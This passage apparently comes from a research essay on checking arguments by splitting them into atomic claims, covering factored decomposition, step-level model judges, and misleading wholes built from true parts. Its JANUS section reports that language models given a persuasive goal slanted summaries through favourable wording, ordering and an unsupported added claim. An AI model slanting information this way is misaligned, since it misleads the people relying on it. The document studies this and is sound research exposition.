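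The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The organisers found the relay less efficient than one person working alone, but they did not make a rigorous comparison. The volunteers spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, so many relays may have run out of time.

The longest relay had 41 players and failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code. Nobody found the mistake in ten minutes, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading what earlier players had tried. He made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

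The organisers doubted that the relay settled anything about factored cognition. They couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulties, and the players had no chance to get better at dividing up work. The players could also read all the earlier notes if they had time, so the relay limited their time more than their access to information.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) also limited people's time, giving judges 90 seconds to answer a question about a passage, typically a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. Some judges saw only the passage, others also saw quotations selected to support each of two answers, and a third group saw written arguments as well.

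The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Judges could click on a quotation to see where it came from, which Ought's judges could not do. The study therefore suggests that people can use small pieces of evidence when they can look up the surrounding text. It didn't test whether they can use them without that option.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

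Isolation is easier to enforce with language models, because a model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used this to test whether splitting a question makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model reaches its answer.

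Their main method, factored decomposition, has three stages:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer first, and it can revise the list as it goes.
3. It reads the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and gives a final answer.

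The model came from the same base as Claude 1.3, an early version of Anthropic's chatbot. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, including some from StrategyQA. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they put a mistake into the written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on that reasoning. In another, they measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

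| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after some examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Comparing the last three rows separates the effect of splitting from the effect of isolation. Writing subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while answering them in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8. Isolation also provided most of the protection against the user's suggestion, because a suggestion left out of a subquestion can't affect its answer. The final stage is still given the original question, which may explain why accuracy fell at all.

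The model lost accuracy because it sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, got no useful answer, and then asked the same thing again. Current models probably write better subquestions, so the exact size of the loss is mainly of historical interest. The study also had a model answer questions, which is different from judging steps that someone else has written.

A more recent study, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), used separate contexts without hiding the evidence. A model judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim, with no option to give a verdict. Then, in a fresh context, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. Three of the four judges tested became less likely to pick a side when the evidence conflicted, and the fourth didn't change. Dividing the work into stages can therefore help even when the judge sees all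 the material at every stage.

### How much context does a step need?

Recent studies of step-by-step checking mostly use models to judge mathematical arguments. They vary in how much of the argument each judge sees, and this makes a large difference to the results.

Judges do worst when they see only the step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,860 steps, already labeled correct or incorrect, from 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. A judge that saw only the problem and one step missed more errors and raised more false alarms than one that saw the same step with the whole solution. Part of the gap arises because the labels count a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, which a judge can't see without the rest of the solution.

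Judging one step at a time wasn't clearly better than judging the solution in one go, even when the model could see the whole solution. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Checking step by step took six rounds, or about 56 model calls per solution, to find as many errors as a single call that judged all the steps together.

Judges can also go wrong in a predictable direction when relevant context is missing. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent gives to a software tool, such as a date in a booking. It measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge ranks a correct value above a wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Four judges scored between 92% and nearly 100% when they could see the step containing the source of the correct value, and between 40% and 49% when that step was removed.

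They did even worse, scoring between 27% and 40%, when the only comparison was between the right value, which was missing from the text, and a wrong value that still appeared there. They preferred the wrong value because they could see it. The judges in the film experiment made a similar mistake when they trusted the quotations about "kids" and "brats".

One remedy is to give the judge exactly what the step depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the earlier steps that are enough to verify it, with none to spare. If the checker removes any of them, nobody can verify the step any more. Their procedure works as follows:

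1. A model identifies the premises of each step.
2. A judge looks for calculation errors in the step by itself.
3. A judge checks whether the step is consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
4. A program follows the links between steps and marks any sound step that rests on a faulty one.

Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "accumulation errors" for the errors found in the last stage. Suppose a solution wrongly states that a box holds 12 apples and then concludes that two boxes hold 24. The second step is valid but relies on the wrong count. A judge checking that step in isolation should accept it, but the program can still flag it.

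This procedure identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than a judge that saw all the preceding steps. Irrelevant context can distract a model, so hiding it helped.

The method works only if it finds the right premises. GPT-4o found between 90% and 94% of them, depending on the dataset. If it finds each premise 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all the premises of a three-premise step only 73% of the time. Premises are also unusually easy to find in mathematical solutions, because they are normally written down a few lines earlier. The fire report's line about other causes has no such short list of premises.

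Barkallah and colleagues go further and have a model rewrite the whole proof as modules before checking it. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The judge of a module also sees the statements, but not the proofs, of any other modules that module relies on. One solution had shown that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The judge noticed the difference when the two statements appeared side by side in one module.

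In a test on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, expert referees found 24 errors. Checking the modules found 66% of these errors in one run, and judging the whole proof found 54%. Of the errors each method reported, 77% and 76% respectively matched one the referees had found.

Isolation explains only part of this result. In the competition problems, a single judge that read the entire rewritten proof also did better than one that read the original, so making the premises explicit helps by itself. The full method also ends with another model reviewing the reported errors alongside the original solution and looking for errors the module judges missed. When the researchers used the reports without this review, the method did worse than judging the whole original solution at once.

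### Narrow questions with the whole proof in view

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, have a model rewrite a solution as a series of records, each stating what has been established so far. One justification links each record to the next, and it must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The judge sees the full proof but only has to decide whether the justification accounts for every change from one record to the next.

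This would help reveal the fire report's unstated premise. If the claim changes from "the fire began in the panel" in one record to "the fire was electrical" in the next, a reader can see the change, and nothing in the report justifies it.

Saldivar and Slivinski compared this method with a judge that assessed the whole proof at once, using 95 machine-written proofs with one planted error each:

| Type of error | Caught by checking each change | Caught by judging the whole |
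|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Theorem that doesn't apply | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from hidden premises. Both did equally well on arithmetic, where the mistake is visible with either method.

On real answers to 185 expert-level questions, however, the narrow checks did not improve precision. They accepted 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. When two models instead rated their confidence in each answer, 97 and 98 of the 105 answers they rated highest were correct. An overview in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) likewise describes judging the whole solution as a strong way to decide whether mathematical reasoning is acceptable. This method is weaker when the reasoning is long, when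 many steps interact, or when someone needs to know where the error is.

The methods in Saldivar and Slivinski's study also made different mistakes. Answers that passed both the narrow checks and one of the overall judges were right 95% to 96% of the time, although requiring both meant that fewer answers passed. This is a reason to use both kinds of judgment when checking a justification.

Two smaller findings also count against relying only on isolated checks. *OPV* (2025), a method for verifying long solutions, instructs its judge to consider the entire solution because later steps may correct earlier ones. For example, a solver might find two roots of an equation and later discard the one that doesn't fit. A judge that saw only the first step would call it wrong. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the model that was best at deciding whether a step followed from the preceding ones was not the best at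 finding the faulty step in a whole chain. A judge's score on isolated steps therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will find errors in a complete argument.

### Would larger trees do better?

Ought responded to its mixed results by saying that the trees were too small. It expected a tree of depth 5 to settle many more claims than one of depth 2, and hoped that larger trees could eventually handle whole collections of books.

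The case of the activists shows why this is plausible. In a larger tree, the opposing expert could write the rebuttal as a claim, "The activists are adults", and support it with several quotations in separate steps. The judge of the main claim would see one clear sentence that sums up evidence from across the review. Ought proposed rebuttals of this kind but didn't test them. A larger tree could also split the steps that were too complex.

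Supporters add that the theory is about trees with far more workers than an experiment can recruit. They have suggested letting software do the splitting and reusing strategies that worked before. They argue that a failure with four steps doesn't show that four thousand would fail. That is fair, but it makes the idea hard to test with people.

Under the weakest-link rule, every step added to a tree is another chance to reject a good argument. At depth 2, Ought's best settings accepted 42% of the true claims, and the trees had 4.2 steps on average. If the steps were independent and equally hard, each would have passed about 81% of the time. A depth-5 tree with the same branching would have about 150 steps, and each would need to pass 99.4% of the time for the tree to still accept 42% of true claims. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but judges would have to wrongly reject only 0.6%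 of them, down from about 19%.

One way to reach such rates is to have many judges vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another under fixed rules. The system split the task into minimal steps and had models vote on each one. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake, which shows that a divided task needn't fail just because it is long.

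In the Towers of Hanoi, though, the positions of the discs and the rules are all you need to work out the next move. The paper also assumes that errors are independent and warns that one unusually hard step can make the whole process fail.

If eleven judges vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But if a misleading quotation lowers each judge's accuracy to 30%, the majority is right only 8% of the time, so more votes would have made the wrong answer about the activists look more certain.

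A larger tree could supply the missing context, but only if whoever builds it knows which context matters. Someone also still has to judge the top step, where the subclaims are combined. *BrainTRACE* (2026), a study of AI reasoning about brain scans, provides limited evidence that this can be hard. Two human reviewers rated the AI's work on six successive steps. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five steps, but 0.31 for the sixth, which combined the earlier findings into a conclusion. The sample was only 60 answers, about ten per step if evenly spread, so the exact figures are uncertain.

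## When every piece is true and the whole is not

A text can mislead even if judges assess every claim correctly. Readers also infer which event came first, what caused what, whether two sentences concern the same person, and which facts matter most. These inferences need not appear in any single claim, so a checker who looks only at individual claims can give a false story a perfect score.

Suppose the fire investigator writes nothing but true sentences. He could still give the insurer a false picture in at least five ways (the details are invented):

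| What misleads | What the report contains | What it leaves out | What the insurer wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "The owner doubled his insurance. The workshop burned down." | He doubled it after the fire, on another building | The owner planned the fire |
| Causal suggestion | "An electrician visited on Monday. On Tuesday the panel caught fire." | He came to give a quote and touched nothing | The electrician caused the fire |
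| Identity | "The panel failed its inspection. The panel is the most deeply burnt spot." | The workshop had two panels | The faulty panel burned |
| Selection | "A neighbour first saw smoke at the panel." | Two other neighbours first saw it at the back door | The witnesses point to the panel |
| Emphasis | Two pages on the burn marks and half a line on the broken window | Nothing | The window hardly matters |

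The common combination rules can't detect the first of these. "All must pass", fraction supported, weakest link and the product of probabilities all depend only on the answers, and none of them depends on the order of the claims. For any reordering π of the claims,

*f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = *f*(*v*_π(1), …, *v*_π(n))

where *v*ᵢ is the verdict on claim *i*. Two texts that make the same claims in a different order therefore get the same score. A date or a word such as "before" can carry the order inside a claim, but only if the author wrote it and the splitter kept it.

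### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test around this weakness called MontageLie, after the film technique of rearranging scenes to give them a new meaning. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to provoke the violence and Amy appears at fault.

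The test has 1,303 instances, each with a source text and a true summary. About half come from television transcripts and half from books. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and a shuffling program turned each summary into lies in three steps:

1. The model split the summary into events in chronological order.
2. The program shuffled the events.
3. The model wrote a new story one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after everything already in the story.

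The third step matters because an account can tell events out of order and still be true. A novel can open with a funeral and then go back to the dead man's childhood. Zheng and colleagues also included true summaries that used flashbacks and similar devices, and the methods they tested scored these about the same as the originals.

They set the difficulty by the share of event pairs that the shuffle reversed:

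ShuffleD = (pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs that *n* events can form. Each summary got one lie at each of four levels: easy (80–90% of pairs reversed), medium (55–65%), hard (30–40%) and extreme (5–15%). Ten events form 45 pairs, so an extreme lie reverses only three to six. Human annotators checked 200 of the lies. At every level, they found that at least 96% had a different meaning from the true summary and at least 98% kept its core events.

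Each method then scored how well the true summaries and the lies matched their sources. The table gives each method's AUC, the percentage chance that it scores a true summary higher than a lie, where guessing would give 50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
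| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance at any level. The same model did noticeably better when it read the whole summary, though still not well.

DoveScore is the researchers' own repair. It separates event facts, which happen at some time, from descriptive facts such as "Octopuses have three hearts". A model checks each fact against the source, then lists the correct events twice, once in the source's order and once in the summary's. The score is

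DoveScore = α × *S*_E × *S*_EO + (1 − α) × *S*_D

Here α is the share of facts that are events, *S*_E is the share of event facts that are correct, *S*_D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and *S*_EO is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two lists.

A summary with eight events and two descriptions, all true, scores 100% on FActScore whatever order the events are in. If half of the event pairs are in the wrong order, DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. But if one of the 28 pairs is in the wrong order, the score is 0.97, even if that pair determines who provoked whom. DoveScore takes an average, so a single decisive error barely lowers the score, as with the fraction-supported rule. This may partly explain why it did slightly worse on the extreme lies than the model reading the whole summary.

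The absolute numbers are dated. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and it both wrote the lies and judged them. Among the Qwen3 models that read whole summaries, the average rose from 50.90 for the smallest to 63.49 for the largest, so today's best models would probably do considerably better. Real propaganda may also differ from machine-written stories. But a better model wouldn't fix FActScore, because its method ignores the order of events. Even a perfect judge would find every event true in both versions and give them the same score.

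### Two people in one biography

True statements can also make a false whole when they are about different people with the same name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked five language models for biographies of people with ambiguous names. They took 500 such names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave the models passages that often covered several people with the same name.

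One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. This combines the swimmer's birth year with the American footballer's death year (both men also appeared in Gunjal and Durrett's tests). Wikipedia supports each date, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although no Dick Hanley was born and died in those years. Another biography gave the explorer John Hemming the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

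The corrected measure, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. The annotators read the paragraph without outside knowledge and decide how many people it seems to describe.
2. They group the facts by apparent person and find the real person who best matches each group.
3. They check every fact in a group against that one person's Wikipedia page.

The score is still the share of supported facts, but a group can no longer borrow support from several people. The Hemming biography falls from 100% to 71%. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automated version scored the same ones:

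| Model | FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

The correction reverses the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying accurate sentences from the passages but worse at keeping the people distinct. The automated version ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, but scored all three too high.

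Rewriting claims to stand alone can expose this error or hide it. If the rewriter relies on the paragraph, "He died in 1970" becomes "Dick Hanley, who was born in 1936, died in 1970", which is false. If the rewriter looks up who died in 1970, the claim becomes "Dick Hanley, the footballer, died in 1970", which is true, and the judge has no sign that the paragraph merged two men. D-FActScore avoids this problem because somebody reads the whole paragraph before anyone checks a fact.

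Chiang and Lee's measure deals only with identity, however. They imagine a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first. They note that neither their measure nor earlier ones would catch this error.

### Accurate facts with a slant

Selection and emphasis can mislead even when no individual claim does. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models slant a summary when they have a reason to. Each of its 160 invented scenarios describes a decision, such as a family's choice of health insurance, and gives three facts in favour and three against.

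The researchers had 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, each summarize the facts twice. For one summary, they told the model to use only the facts provided. For the other, they gave it a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to sign up. The facts and their order in the prompt stayed the same, and the researchers never told the model to mislead anyone.

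The goal hardly changed which facts appeared:

| Instructions | Favourable facts included | Adverse facts included |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| With a goal | 98.9% | 98.5% |

It changed the presentation much more. Three favourable and three adverse facts form nine mixed pairs, and the share of pairs with the favourable fact first rose by 0.106 on average, or about one extra pair per summary. A judge model also rated the wording of each fact as −1 (against the goal), 0 (neutral) or 1 (for the goal). The average rating rose by 0.202, equivalent to about one mention in five moving from neutral to favourable. Wording shifted significantly in all 12 configurations, order in 11, and the space given to each side in seven.

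In the insurance example, the family might have to pay up to $8,900 a year, which the slanted summary described as "just $8,900". A splitter would probably extract the true claim that the maximum is $8,900 and drop "just", because claim extractors like Claimify deliberately leave out unverifiable elements. The summary also added that the plan's restrictions keep premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. Checking each claim separately would catch that addition but miss the slant.

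Two annotators compared the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary was which. For each pair, they chose which summary, if either, gave a better impression than the evidence warranted. They chose the summary with a goal in 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones. The scores therefore track something readers perceive, but the annotators did not choose the slanted summary in 44% of judgments on the most distorted pairs. The judge model was also small, and its ratings of wording matched a human check in only 79 of 100 cases.

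### When the caveats disappear

JANUS keeps nearly all the facts in place, while *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when facts drop out. Groups of AI agents discussed contested questions drawn from 710 moral dilemmas posted on Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split the background to each question into atomic facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the group then talked for three rounds.

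By the end, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could communicate with each other. Discussion caused much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they all communicated with each other, but 19.2% over three rounds without interaction. The agents tended to keep broad statements and drop specific ones.

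GPT-5 then received only the surviving facts and judged whether they gave a misleading picture of the original issue:

| Facts given to GPT-5 | Misleading on dilemmas | Misleading on news |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by at least one agent, after round 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| Kept by at least one agent, after round 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| Kept by every agent, after round 3 | 97.2% | 89.8% |

The surviving facts were accurate but misleading without the conditions and counterevidence that had put them in context. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues used less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full background. After discussion, the group got 19.2% of them wrong. Lost facts may explain only part of this, since agents can also persuade each other of a wrong answer.

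These results depend heavily on GPT-5, which both chose the critical facts and judged the reconstructions. Human annotators agreed with its choice of critical facts about 77% of the time. Any summary has to leave things out, so some loss is harmless. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish useful compression from the loss of a caveat that changes the meaning.

A checker who extracts claims from a justification can lose caveats in the same way. Comparing the claims with the report would reveal that loss. But if the investigator had left the broken window out of the report, the checker would need the investigator's file to discover the omission.

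### No general rule for a safe split

Ideally, a checker could prove that a split was safe before sending the pieces to judges. One way to state the requirement is that the original text *T* is true exactly when all its claims are:

*T* ⟺ *a*₁ ∧ *a*₂ ∧ … ∧ *a*ₙ

MontageLie and the merged biographies break this from right to left, because every claim is true and the text is false.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, looked for an accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves truth. They reviewed 121 works published up to the end of August 2026 and found none. They note that this finding covers only the works they reviewed and doesn't prove that no criterion exists. They suggest starting with natural logic, which works directly on ordinary sentences instead of translating them into formulas, and testing whether existing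 splitters satisfy a criterion written in it.

Even a split that preserves truth could lose what a text implies. Take "The electrician rewired the panel and the fire broke out." In elementary logic, an "and" sentence is true exactly when both parts are, so splitting it in two preserves its truth. But most readers will understand that the rewiring came first and probably caused the fire. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature. Kekatos and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' argument that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support.

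The survey also describes true material presented in a false context, such as a real photograph of another event, a genuine quotation without the sentence that qualified it, or a correct statistic about the wrong population. Nobody has altered the photograph, so inspecting it more closely won't help. The problem is how the material, the claim it is supposed to support and the context relate to each other, and Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a check has to take all three as input. Dey and Collomosse attempted a limited version of this with the slots they kept to detect evidence combined from different events.

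### Adding claims about the relations

The natural repair is to state the missing relations as separate claims. A judge with the policy documents can tell that the claim "The owner doubled his insurance before the fire" is false. Somebody can also check the claim "The panel that failed its inspection is the panel that burned."

The difficulty is the number of possible relations between claims. With *n* claims there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each claim can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The number of groups of two or more is 2ⁿ − *n* − 1, which grows even faster.

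| Claims | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 57 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 33 | 528 | About 8.6 billion |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 10³⁰ |

At FActScore's price of about $4 for a biography with some 33 claims, checking one relation for each of the 528 pairs of claims would cost about $64. Errors would also increase. If judges wrongly reject 1% of sound relations, a biography whose relations are all sound will still get about five rejections, so it will fail if every check must pass.

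Some relations need far fewer checks. If each event came before the next one in the story, every pair is in the right order, so ten events need nine checks rather than 45. The same is true of identity, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Zheng and colleagues avoided pairwise comparisons to save computation and had a model sort the whole list at once. The model has to see all the events together, so the check is no longer isolated.

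This shortcut doesn't work for causes, because the first event in a story may have caused the last without causing anything in between. A checker could limit itself to the causal links that the text suggests, but someone has to read the whole text to find them. Suggestions are also easy to miss. For example, the model trained on ClaimDecomp missed most of the implied questions.

Checking every pair might still not be enough. Consider three statements:

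- The fire began in the panel or the heater.
- It did not begin in the panel.
- It did not begin in the heater.

Three claims can be inconsistent even if any two of them can be true together. Causes can also work jointly. Suppose damp air and a panel's missing cover together started a fire, but neither would have done so alone. A judge who considers only one of these causes might reasonably say that it wouldn't have started the fire.

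Selection defeats the repair more thoroughly. If the investigator leaves out the two neighbours who saw smoke at the back door, their testimony is not among the *n* claims, so no pair or larger group contains it. The checker would have to add a claim such as "The report mentions all the important testimony", which a judge can't assess without the whole file. Claims about emphasis, such as "The report gives the broken window enough space", are no easier to assess, because they depend on how much the window matters compared with everything else. Weighing rival explanations of the fire requires the same kind of overview.

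A closed question can still be useful here if it is about the whole text. In the JANUS experiment, annotators picked which of two summaries gave too favourable an impression, or answered "neither". Their answers were as simple as a yes or no, but they had to read both summaries and all six facts to choose.

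## Steps that new information can defeat

Even if an investigator writes an honest report, with nothing left out or misleadingly arranged, a fact that nobody knew at the time can make its conclusion unreasonable. The new fact needn't contradict anything in the report, so someone who checks the report piece by piece may find that every piece still passes.

### Proofs and defeasible arguments

Formal proofs are monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Adding a premise to such an argument can leave its conclusion unjustified.

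In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock explains the difference by what a person has to give up when rejecting a conclusion. Anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid proof must also deny at least one of its premises. Someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white must drop that conclusion after seeing a black one, but can still believe that the earlier swans were white.

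Pollock considers defeasible reasoning the norm and deduction the exception. The fire report relies on several types of it that he describes. The neighbour believed what he saw. The investigator assumed that the workshop hadn't changed much between the fire and his visit. His rule about deep burning has the form "most As are Bs, and this is an A, so this is a B", which Pollock calls the statistical syllogism.

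A defeater is information that should make someone withdraw the conclusion of a defeasible argument. Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, his statement rebuts that conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the argument's premises support its conclusion. If Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's statement is no longer a reason to believe that some swans are not white. Simon's statement still gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

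### The window and the candle

Consider only the part of the fire report that goes from the burn marks to the panel:

1. The panel is the most deeply burnt spot.
2. Deep burning usually marks the origin of a fire.
3. So the fire probably began in the panel.

A broken window that let air feed the fire beside the panel would be an undercutting defeater, because it would weaken the burn marks as evidence without suggesting that the fire began elsewhere. If someone instead found the remains of a candle that had been burning at the far end of the workshop, that would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be a reason to think the fire began somewhere else.

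Neither discovery makes premise 1 or premise 2 false. The panel is as deeply burnt as before, and "usually" allows for exceptions. Further discoveries can also defeat earlier defeaters, so the right conclusion can change several times. The table assumes that the burn marks and the candle are about equally good evidence:

| What the insurer learns, in order | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Where the fire probably began |
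|---|---|---|---|
| The panel is the most deeply burnt spot | True | True | The panel |
| A candle had been burning at the far end | True | True | Unclear |
| The window beside the panel is broken, so air probably fed the fire there | True | True | The far end |
| Firefighters broke the window after putting the fire out | True | True | Unclear |

The second row follows Pollock's advice for a similar case. If one reliable person says it is raining and another says it isn't, someone in a windowless room should form no belief about the weather. In the last row, the firefighters' account defeats the point about the window, so the burn marks count as evidence again.

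Any combination rule that receives only the answers about premises 1 and 2 gets two yeses in every row, so it must give the same verdict in every row. Adding a check on the inference doesn't solve the problem. The question "Does [the panel is the most deeply burnt spot] support [the fire began in the panel]?" has the same wording in every row, and an isolated judge who knows nothing about the window can reasonably answer yes each time.

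The candle would cast doubt on one line in the full report, "No other cause fits better", but a judge can't check that line in isolation.

Pollock points out that thinking more about the same facts can also reveal a defeater. A judge might see the broken window in a photograph, answer yes, and realise an hour later that air from the window could explain the burning.

### Toulmin's place for exceptions

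Stephen Toulmin gave exceptions a place of their own in the structure of an argument. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the six elements that Toulmin distinguished in 1958, using Toulmin's example of a man called Harry:

| Element | What it does | Harry | The fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Harry is a British subject | The fire began in the panel |
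| Datum | Gives the fact behind the claim | Harry was born in Bermuda | The panel is the most deeply burnt spot |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from datum to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Deep burning usually marks the origin |
| Backing | Shows why the warrant holds | Laws on nationality | A study of test fires |
| Qualifier | Says how strong the step is | Presumably | Probably |
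| Rebuttal | Names the exceptions | Unless his parents were aliens, or he became an American | Unless a draught fed the fire there |

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is broader than Pollock's because it covers circumstances that set the warrant aside as well as those that defeat the conclusion. It therefore includes the draught, which Pollock would call an undercutting defeater.

According to Toulmin, a datum and the absence of an exception are both relevant to a conclusion, but in different ways. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens removes one possible objection to that presumption, but would not by itself suggest that he is British.

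This makes the template "Does [evidence] support [claim]?" ambiguous. An intact window would be no reason by itself to think that the fire began in the panel, but it would make the argument from the burn marks safer. Two judges who agree on what the window shows might therefore disagree about whether it supports the claim. A checker would do better with a separate template for exceptions, such as "Did [exception] occur?", where a yes counts against the step.

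### Adding up the effects on atomic claims

If new information can change a conclusion, perhaps a checker could work out how that information affects each atomic claim and add up the results. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) studied how judgments about atomic claims, which they call atoms, relate to the judgment about a whole sentence, first for ordinary inference and then for defeasible inference.

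In the ordinary task, called natural language inference (NLI), a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis. The judge decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the hypothesis is neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger took 1,000 examples whose premises were image captions, had a language model split each hypothesis into atoms, and computed the overall label with three rules:

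- If the premise entails every atom, it entails the hypothesis.
- If the premise contradicts at least one atom, it contradicts the hypothesis.
- Otherwise, the hypothesis is neutral.

In one example, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise entails that there are two people but contradicts the atom that they are men, so it contradicts the hypothesis.

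The table compares the accuracy of each model's direct answer with the accuracy of the label computed from its answers about the atoms:

| Model | Whole hypothesis | Computed from atoms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.9% |

All six models scored 2.3 to 8.5 points lower with atoms. Missing atoms explain little of this, because the atoms covered the full hypothesis in 49 of the 50 examples that Srikanth and Rudinger checked. The atoms were often harder to judge. Some were oddly worded, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich", and others lost the connection between a person in the premise and the same person in the hypothesis. In one case, GPT-4o left out the only atom that made the hypothesis neutral, one about a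 sidewalk, because it wrongly classified the atom as not following from the hypothesis.

Better wording or a better model could fix these faults, but the rules themselves also have a gap, which probably matters little for image captions. Suppose the premise is "exactly one of the two lamps is on" and the hypothesis is "both lamps are on". The premise contradicts the hypothesis, but "the left lamp is on" and "the right lamp is on" are each neutral when checked separately, so the rules give the wrong label.

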